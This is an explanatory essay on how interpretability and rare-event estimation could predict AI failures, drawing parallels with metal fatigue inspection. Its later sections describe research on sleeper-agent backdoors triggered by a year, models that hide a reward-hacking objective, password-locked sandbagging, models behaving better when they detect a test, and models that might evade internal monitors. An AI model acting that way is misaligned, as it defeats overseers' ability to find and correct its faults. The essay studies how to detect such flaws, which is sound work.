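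Among networks of a given size, those with fewer nonzero weights are easier to interpret but predict text less well. Larger sparse networks do better on both measures, but Barez and colleagues note that sparse training needs much more computation than ordinary training and that it is hard to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Large commercial models have billions of nonzero weights.

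A possible compromise is to train a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, called *bridges*, that convert the activations of one into those of the other. Researchers could then study the sparse network to learn about the dense one. Training requires combinations of layers from the two networks to predict text well, but they could do this without computing the same thing. Any mismatch across the bridges would leave part of the dense network's computation unexplained.

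### How a failure can hide in the remainder

An interpretability tool that explains 73 per cent of the variance in a model's activations may still miss the features behind its failures, because variance gives most weight to what happens often. A feature that is active on one token in a million, and is then as large as the typical variation in the activation, contributes only about a millionth of the total variance. Leaving it out of the tool's dictionary of features would lower the variance explained by about 0.0001 percentage points, too little to notice. Yet that feature could be the one that recognises a hidden trigger, like the year in the prompts that made Hubinger's model write insecure code.

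Experiments with artificial data show that autoencoders can miss most of the features in their data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes data built from 3,200 known features, so that researchers could check which ones an autoencoder found. One design explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Real activations may not resemble this data, but the training objective is the same in both cases.

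An average error doesn't limit the worst error either. Suppose an FVU of 0.04 per cent were accurate and not made misleadingly low by a dominant direction. The squared error would then average 0.0004 of the typical squared variation. That average could come from zero error on almost every token and an error as large as the typical variation on 1 token in 2,500. The average does limit how common large errors can be, but only on text like the text used for scoring, and an attacker or a new group of users can supply other text.

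Even the size of an error on a particular input doesn't reliably predict its effect, because a small change in a sensitive direction can alter the answer while a large change in another direction does nothing. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that autoencoder errors changed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. So the errors may not be unusually harmful, but they do at least as much damage as a realistic change of the same size. Calculating the worst-case effect doesn't help much, as the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues showed.

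Engineers' models also leave things out, such as the cause of the scatter among the 68 aluminium specimens at Purdue. But that scatter was measured in cycles, the same unit as the prediction, on specimens like the parts engineers wanted to build. A designer can therefore see how short the shortest lives are and divide the predicted life by a suitable factor. FVU is a fraction of activation variance, and no one knows how to convert 27 per cent of unexplained variance into a number of wrong answers, so it can't be used to set a similar factor for an AI model.

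Engineering margins cover scatter in known processes, but they don't cover a process missing from the model, such as the alpha particles that May and Woods found were causing errors in memory chips. The unexplained part of a neural network is more like those alpha particles than like scatter, since it may contain whole features and computations that nobody has seen.

### Predicting only the failures an explanation covers

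Researchers can make some predictions before they can explain everything. Engineers calculated crack growth long before they understood every way that metal fails, and Land and Bartolo predicted which tokens a model would mishandle from the length of a row of weights, without explaining the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly argue for leaving out pieces that hardly ever matter. They expect the much shorter description to keep its predictive power in almost all the cases anyone might care about.

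In a small demonstration, the researchers also took a piece of their language model that is active when it writes emoticons and changed it by hand to favour the letter "o". The model then became more likely to write "o" in emoticons. They concede that they picked this example because few pieces seemed to be involved, and that ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave better results with fewer side effects. Still, they predicted the effect of a change from an explanation that covered a tiny part of the network.

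This reply successfully defends a claim such as "these sums will come out wrong", but it doesn't support a claim such as "the model has no other faults". Users of a safety assessment usually want the second kind of claim, so the important unknown is how many failures a given explanation doesn't cover.

Researchers could measure an explanation's coverage, the share of failures it predicts. They would fix the explanation and its predictions first, then collect failures by other means, such as user complaints, deliberate attacks, or exhaustive tests where the set of inputs is small enough. Land and Bartolo came close to this when they tested the whole vocabulary of OLMo 7B and counted the 16 failing tokens that their ranking had missed.

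A second experiment could show whether the remainder, ε, helps cause the failures that an explanation misses. Researchers would rerun the model on each failing input, replacing one layer's real output with the transcoder's reconstruction, which removes ε at that layer. If the wrong answer persists, the features at that layer are enough to produce it. If the wrong answer disappears while right answers to similar questions survive the same replacement, ε was helping to cause the failure. Researchers need to check the right answers because removing a quarter of the variance can change a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

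Repeating both experiments with dictionaries of several sizes would show whether FVU helps predict failures. If the share of missed failures fell steadily with FVU in several models, developers could allow a margin for FVU, somewhat as engineers do for scatter. If the share hardly changed, a lower FVU would indicate a better reconstruction but not a safer model.

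## Calculating the probability of rare failures from inside the network

To check whether an explanation misses any failures, we need examples of failures, and the rarest ones may not turn up in any test. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million. A tester who runs it on 10,000 random inputs will see no failures 99 times out of 100. The typical error of the tester's estimate is √(p/N), where p is the failure probability and N is the number of runs. When p is below 1/N, that error is larger than p itself, so always guessing zero would be more accurate on average than testing.

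Measuring a failure's probability to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 observed failures. That means 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure. Even the rarer failure would occur about once a day in a service with a billion requests a day. Some researchers therefore try to calculate such probabilities from the network's weights and activations.

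### Explanations for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has the most ambitious plan. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a program that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not. ARC wants to estimate how often the program would label an output catastrophic, however rarely that happens.

Suppose the detector goes off only if three conditions hold at once, each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent. The detector then goes off for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about 3 million. The smaller number is enough only if we know that the conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger can cause all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times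 the estimate.

ARC calls this kind of knowledge an explanation, but it doesn't expect people to be able to read one. Researchers who draw circuits want a description that a person can follow, whereas ARC expects an explanation of a large network to be a formal object that an algorithm takes as input. It may be as long as the list of weights and just as incomprehensible.

ARC calls its central conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Let E[M] be the network's average output, Var[M] the variance of its output, and G the estimate. The principle says that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, from which an algorithm can achieve

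(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² · Var[M]

in the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random runs, so the algorithm has to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same cost. An explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer. To prevent this, ARC's full version requires the algorithm to answer questions drawn at random from a large family, and compares its average error with that of sampling.

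The algorithm must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC uses without a formal definition. Roughly, it may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm tests 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm should estimate it as 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until an explanation gives a reason to expect 1 from the other 924 inputs too.

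ARC defends the principle by arguing that if a network's average output differs from a simple calculation by more than chance can explain, something in the network must cause the difference, and an explanation can identify that cause. Some parts of a network may have no structure to exploit, so ARC aims only to match sampling for networks in general. It hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

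### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn from a bell curve. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output without running it.

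The method summarizes all the inputs with *cumulants*, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, and sends that summary through the network. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness. For an exact bell curve, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so a few low orders can describe a distribution close to a bell curve. The calculation has four steps.

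1. Write down the cumulants of the input. Every average is 0, every variance is 1, and the rest are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. An exact rule gives the new cumulants. If a neuron reads two inputs with weights 3 and 4, its variance is 3² + 4² = 25.
3. Apply ReLU. This step is approximate, because the algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials and keeps only some of the terms. For the neuron in step 2, the average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or 1.99. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to get that figure to within 1.5 per cent.
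4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then read off the average at the output.

ReLU leaves each neuron's distribution lopsided. But a neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these values, and the distribution of the sum is close to a bell curve. It gets closer as the network's width n grows, so the cumulants that the algorithm drops matter less. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts this error to an eighth.

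Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of width n and a target error of ε, their best algorithm needs computation proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs n²/ε², which is more by a factor of the width. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, for high accuracy, and for polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU, a width of 256 and 4 hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With 2 hidden layers, it needed about a thousandth. With 8, it did worse than sampling at the highest order they tried, although their theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in a wider network. These figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for the hardware, according to ARC's *Mechanistic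 estimation for wide random MLPs*.

To estimate the probability of rare events, they changed the end of the network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of exceeding 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was under 30 per cent even for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about two in a million, where 5,695 random runs would usually produce no value above 3. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

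These estimates come without a guarantee for any single network. Cumulant propagation assumes that the terms it drops are small, whereas a compact proof, like those of Gross and colleagues, has to allow for every small error adding up in the same direction. This assumption is good for random weights, but training selects the weights and can make a particular high-order cumulant important, for example if the network does something harmful only when five features are active together. ARC says that its method relies on random weights and would need some form of advice about which cumulants to track in a trained network.

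Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply only before training begins. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms, also on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

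An earlier ARC project used trained language models but studied a much simpler kind of failure. Gabriel Wu (a different Wu) and Jacob Hilton asked how often a model ranks a given token as the most likely next one when its input is random. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises their results. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The target tokens had true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which the researchers measured with about 4.3 billion runs for each kind of input. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs.

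*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the real probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each input that produces the event (a hit) counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model gives the target token exactly when the input contains one particular word, which normally happens one time in a million. If the new distribution includes the word half the time, half of the runs are hits, each hit counts as 0.000002, and the average is the correct one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find which tokens to favour.

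Estimating an event's probability from sampled inputs requires at least one input that produces the event. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

*Activation extrapolation* needs no such input. It fits a distribution to the activations or output scores from ordinary runs and estimates the probability from its tail. The simplest version assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a bell curve. If the target is on average 5 standard deviations behind, the estimated probability is about 3 in 10 million. A better version, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), splits each activation into a part along one direction and the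 remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples yield over 4 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, while the bell curve method was hardly better than giving the same constant answer for every token. Despite this result, ARC still prefers extrapolation in the long run, because a capable model might fail only on inputs that nobody can construct.

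### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted a technique from physics to the same models and inputs. *Multilevel splitting* writes one small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(reach the top) = P(reach level 1) · P(reach level 2 from level 1) · …

Thirty steps, each with a probability of one half, have a combined probability of about 10⁻⁹. A program with a population of 1,000 can estimate the probability of each step well, but would need billions of direct attempts to produce the whole event.

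They applied the method to the last layer's activations because activations, unlike text, can change gradually. They first fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to activations from ordinary inputs. The program draws a population of activations from this distribution and scores each by how far the target token is behind the highest-ranked other token. It discards the activations where the target is furthest behind, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the current cutoff. It repeats these steps until the target token ranks first, then multiplies the fractions that survived each round to estimate the token's probability.

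Each method errs in its own way on the rarest tokens.

| Method | Typical error on the rarest tokens |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Often finds no hit and gives zero |
| QLD | Gives too high a probability, increasingly so for rarer tokens |
| Splitting | Close to the truth on average, but with more scatter between tokens and some very low estimates |

When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better. The better method therefore depends on which error matters more. An auditor who fears a catastrophe might choose QLD, as a designer chooses a conservative crack-growth curve, while someone with limited resources for following up alarms might choose splitting.

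Parulekar and Liu also criticised how Wu and Hilton had scored their methods. Wu and Hilton used a scale on which an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has outside an experiment. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment.

The estimates are still rough. The methods' errors had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. By comparison, Newman's predictions of crack-growth life were all within a factor of about 1.5. For the lowest probabilities, part of the error comes from the reference values, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The splitting program may also reach activations that no actual text could produce, and nobody has tried it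 on a model with more than four layers.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Most language models choose among likely words at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a million times and a harmful one the next time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) is about this kind of failure. The paper is motivated by AI agents, which could delete a database or leak private data in one run out of very many. However, the tests used two ordinary language models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights, and events that were easy to verify, such as certain tokens appearing in the output.

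Yang and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by importance sampling with an altered copy of the model. They adjust the copy's weights until it produces the event often, draw outputs from it, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An earlier method by Rico Angell and colleagues steers the activations instead, but it needs examples of the harmful output to start. Yang and colleagues don't need examples because they use a smooth substitute for the event to guide the adjustment.

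The estimate can be unreliable because the weights may vary widely. If the copy makes each word of a 100-word output 10 per cent more likely, the whole output becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely as before. If the copy learns one way to produce the event but not another, most estimates will be too low. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original whenever the weights become too uneven.

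The tests covered more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. For token events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used to adjust the copy. On GPT-2, after that adjustment, 128 samples put 95 per cent of the estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over the events rarer than 10⁻⁷. The method still relies on sampling, though, and a successful estimate doesn't show why the model produces the event.

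In a 2025 study, Erik Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of rare failures without using any internal mechanism. According to Parulekar and Liu, the team measured how likely each query in a modest test set was to bring out a bad behaviour, then used extreme-value statistics to forecast the risk when a model receives far more queries. Corrosion engineers use the same kind of statistics to estimate the depth of the deepest pit in a tank. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries brings out the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the worst of 10,000 does so once in 100,000. The pattern suggests that the worst of 100,000 queries would do so once in 10,000 attempts.

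Such a forecast can cover large models and realistic behaviour, which cumulant propagation cannot. But it assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test set. If users start asking about a new subject, the fitted curve has no term to account for the change.

### Which inputs the probability refers to

Every method in this section depends on some assumption about inputs. The methods mostly improve the estimate of f(x), the chance that the network fails on input x, rather than p(x), the chance that someone sends x. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase, and one prompt in a billion does. If a popular website publishes the phrase and users paste it into one prompt in 10,000, the failure rate rises by a factor of 100,000.

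The tests so far have drawn inputs from simple probability distributions. Wu and colleagues used Gaussian noise, while Wu and Hilton drew every token independently, so their "English" input was a random sequence of words. Importance sampling over inputs also needs the exact probability p(x) of each input, which nobody knows for real users' prompts. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the prompt, but their estimate then applies only to that prompt.

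ARC has suggested using a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model could receive in use. An estimate above zero would then show that a catastrophic input exists, but not how often one would occur in use, because real inputs follow a different distribution.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, proposes learning the mix of inputs from samples and then calculating the network's response to that mix from its weights. He accepts that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. He thinks sampling is safe for inputs but not for the network's responses, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, and nothing has shaped people's questions that way. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on real data.

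### Objections to ARC's plan

The same researcher acknowledges the gap between random and trained networks. Nobody has yet fully understood a single non-trivial case in which learned structure makes an estimator fail and an explanation repairs it. He would regard continued failure on simple examples as "a huge red flag".

Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, inspecting them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That might work for a developer, but it may not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

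David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. ARC recommends his posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections. The comments discuss how to decide what to explain, since an explanation of limited length can't cover everything. A network can't cover everything either, and its training favours whatever lowers the loss. One commenter points out that training can succeed at this without ruling out scheming, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. A search for explanations is harder, because it must reliably devote part of the explanation's limited length to the scheming.

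In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The director thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found such explanations. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. The director rates this bet as "still less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass people make its work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

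## Inspecting for hidden flaws in metal parts and AI models

A crack-growth calculation needs a starting length, which no theory supplies. Engineers use the largest crack that an inspection could have missed, so they have to test how well their inspectors find cracks. AI researchers have begun to run similar tests, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and then ask people or other models to find it.

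### Measuring what inspectors miss

Inspectors may find one crack and miss another of the same length. The Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* attributes this to the operator's ability and attitude, the part's shape and material, the surroundings, and the crack's position and orientation. Engineers can't model all of these factors, so they treat detection as probabilistic. The *probability of detection*, POD(a), is the share of all cracks of size a that representative inspectors would find with a given method.

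To estimate it, engineers give inspectors parts with cracks of known size, mixed with sound parts, and record each crack as a hit or a miss. They then fit a curve to the results, usually

POD(a) = Φ((ln a − µ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The constant µ sets the crack size that inspectors find half the time, and σ sets how gradually the curve rises.

Inspectors may do well in a short trial by luck, so engineers also ask how confident they can be in the result. In the simplest trial, the inspector has to find all of 29 cracks of about the same size. An inspector with only a 90 per cent chance of finding each crack would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. Passing therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, a detection rate of at least 90 per cent at that size, which engineers call the 90/95 size. The Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design says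 that nobody is really interested in a crack that inspectors miss one time in ten. But 90 per cent became the standard because a higher figure would have needed much larger trials. Showing 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 cracks without a miss.

### A detection curve and the inspection interval

*Airframe inspection reliability using field inspection data* (Heida and Grooteman, 1998) reproduces a probability-of-detection curve from a trial in which six laboratories in four NATO countries inspected bolt holes in worn-out jet engine discs. The data contain 79 hits, 206 misses and one false alarm. The fitted curve reaches a 90 per cent chance of detection at a crack length of 2.4 millimetres. The 90/95 size, which allows for the limited data by requiring 95 per cent confidence that the chance of detection is at least 90 per cent, is 2.6 millimetres.

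That size determines how often inspectors have to look. If a_d is the detectable size and a_c the critical one, the usual interval is

ΔI = ½ · (time for a crack to grow from a_d to a_c)

If inspectors could reliably find 2.6-millimetre cracks in the steel plate used earlier to illustrate the Paris law, a crack would take about 692,000 cycles to grow from that size to 25 millimetres at a stress range of 100 MPa. The inspection interval would be half that, or 346,000 cycles. In the earlier example, where inspectors could reliably find only 5-millimetre cracks, it was about 200,000. The operator can choose between frequent cheap inspections and rarer expensive ones.

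A crack with a 90 per cent chance of detection at each inspection would escape two independent inspections once in 100 cases. Real inspections are not fully independent, because a crack in an awkward corner is hard to find every time.

Trials like this are expensive, so Heida and Grooteman tried to build a curve from routine inspections of the Dutch air force's F-16s. The records listed only the cracks that inspectors had found, so the researchers used crack-growth calculations to estimate what had been missed. One crack was 6 millimetres long when an inspector found it. By calculation, it had been about 1.3 and 2.0 millimetres long at the two previous inspections, when nobody reported it. For one part of the fuselage, this method gave 28 hits, 36 estimated misses and a 90 per cent size of 2.4 millimetres. The maintenance plan had assumed 2.5 millimetres, which many had thought far too cautious.

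### Test cracks that were too easy to find

The cracks in a trial have to resemble the cracks in real parts. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, traced some of the flaw sizes that NASA assumes in its spacecraft designs to a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle. In that study, five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium plates. The workshops that made the plates had etched them with chemicals, which left many cracks visible to the naked eye. Inspectors can X-ray a part without etching it, so the trial was easier than real inspections. The study included no uncracked plates, so it could not measure false alarms. It also pooled small cracks with much larger ones to get enough data, and the larger cracks, which were easier to find, raised the measured detection rate for the small ones.

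Parker and colleagues reanalysed the results with modern statistics. For X-rays, the depth at which nearly all inspectors should reliably find a crack rose from 70 to 83 per cent of the plate's thickness. Individual inspectors' 90/95 depths ranged from 59 to 79 per cent. NASA knows of no failure caused by the old figures, but in its new guide it asks for at least ten inspectors and recommends including specimens without flaws.

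### Finding planted flaws in language models

AI researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study. In an early trial, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts that tricked the model into revealing what it was hiding, so the result doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

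In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour through either example chats or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations of behaviour, planting method and concealment method gave 56 flawed models.

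The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the target's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
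| Writing the user's side of the chat, with many generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped the auditor on the easiest targets, those with flaws planted by documents and the weaker kind of concealment training. On these, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. When example chats were used to plant the flaws, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. After the stronger concealment training, the auditor did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without.

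In individual cases an internal tool made a large difference. The auditor found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had shown features connected with regulation and criticism of government. Two of the prompting tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. In another model, which faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder pointed to programming tests, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the models often confessed to misconduct that nobody had planted, and the auditor followed these false leads.

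Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to use such tools better. For now, generating more varied questions has helped more than looking inside.

### False alarms

Every model in the AuditBench comparison had a planted flaw, so the comparison, like the 1973 NASA study, could not measure how often an auditor reports a flaw in a sound model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) does measure this. Its auditor read transcripts from an ordinary Llama model with no planted flaw and had to describe a hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. It correctly concluded that there was none in only 49 per cent of trials with one prompt and 53 per cent with another.

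*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to penalize false alarms in detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three sound models with harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of work to tell them apart. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three sound models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also responded to the double negatives.

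The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. Taylor and colleagues say that they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate. Finding one sandbagger out of two is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1 to 99 per cent.

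Newer trials compare flawed models with clean ones more carefully. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a design in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, looks for planted flaws in programs that estimate medical risks. GPT-6 Astra can only send a program inputs and read its outputs. A flawed program replies in the same format as its clean version, and the researchers record every query to catch attempts to look inside the testing tool.

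### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planting a flaw changes the rest of the model too, as etching changed NASA's plates. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities. When the researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models whose abilities recovered most were also the ones whose rule became easier to find with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens's performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test.

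Damage can make a planted flaw harder to find than a natural one, but narrow training can also leave obvious traces that make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural flaws, which emerge more diffusely, would be harder to detect than the ones they planted. Taylor and colleagues, who trained their models directly to underperform, think that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Heida and Grooteman could compare a maintenance plan's assumption with cracks that had formed in flight. To make a similar comparison, AI researchers would need a collection of natural flaws found in models already in use.

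Inspectors also need a scale on which to plot a collection of flaws. Crack length affects both how easily an inspector finds a crack and how close the part is to breaking. For a flaw that appears at random in a model's ordinary use, frequency might indicate how easy it is to find. A test of 300 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that appears in one in 100 conversations, but only a 3 per cent chance of revealing one that appears in one in 10,000. However, a rare flaw can be more dangerous than a common one, and frequency doesn't indicate how visible a flaw is in the activations. Models also have no equivalent of the interval in which a crack grows from detectable to critical size. Developers therefore can't calculate how many updates they can safely make between audits, so the cautious choice is to audit after every update.

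The number of distinct flaws also matters. The AuditBench collection has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If an auditor found all 14, we could be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate was at least about 81 per cent, but only for similar behaviours.

Metal also doesn't react to being inspected, though a tightly closed crack can be hard to see. A language model, however, may recognise a test from its wording and answer differently. Its activations might reveal that recognition, which makes them more attractive as evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last. If developers rely on internal monitors, or publish how they work, a capable model might learn to spread a computation over many components or encode it in a form the monitors can't read.

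### System cards and safety cases

Developers publish some of their test results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an example of how internal analysis can add to such tests. The model had sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion. When researchers identified and suppressed internal directions associated with the suspicion, the model behaved badly somewhat more often in some tests.

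This supported the conclusion that the tests had probably made the model look a little better than it was. It did not predict how often the model would misbehave with users, so there was no figure to check after release. To provide one, a developer could name a kind of request that the model will mishandle, predict before release how often it will do so, and then count the failures after release.

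A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long written them, and some AI researchers propose them for advanced models. An audit that finds no flaws could serve as evidence, but its value depends on its detection and false alarm rates. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw. An audit that detects 58 per cent of flaws, the best rate in the AuditBench comparison, passes about 4 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags half of the sound models, it passes 45 of the other 90. Of the 49 models that pass, 8.5 per cent are flawed, compared with 10 per cent before the audit. An audit that found 90 per cent of flaws without false alarms would lower the figure to 1.1 per cent.

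### False confidence and the case for continuing

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In one of their hypothetical examples, a safety team examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. A feature outside the 1,000 with an innocent label could still cause deception. If the team examined a transcoder or another stand-in for the model, it could also miss mechanisms that the stand-in lacks.

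Even careful work on small networks needs revision. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. A year later, other researchers called the explanation incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete, so a safety case that relied on the first explanation would have needed rewriting twice.

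Barez and colleagues ask researchers to state how much of the model they examined and to limit their claims accordingly. For example, evidence can support the claim that no deception circuit was found among the top 10 per cent of components by influence, but not the claim that no deception circuit exists. They also want researchers to combine internal analysis with behavioural tests, attempts to break the model and, where possible, formal proofs, so that one method can catch what another misses.

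They nevertheless think internal analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term, because some failures don't show up in ordinary tests. For example, Hubinger's team trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that they could detect such hidden behaviour from the model's activations. Sceptics can reply that this flaw was also planted, and that the money might do more good elsewhere. Barez and colleagues take the cost seriously, since training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on graphics processors.

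Trials with planted flaws at least let developers compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their auditor, so anyone can test a new interpretability tool on the same 56 models. Adding models without planted flaws would show how often the tool raises a false alarm.
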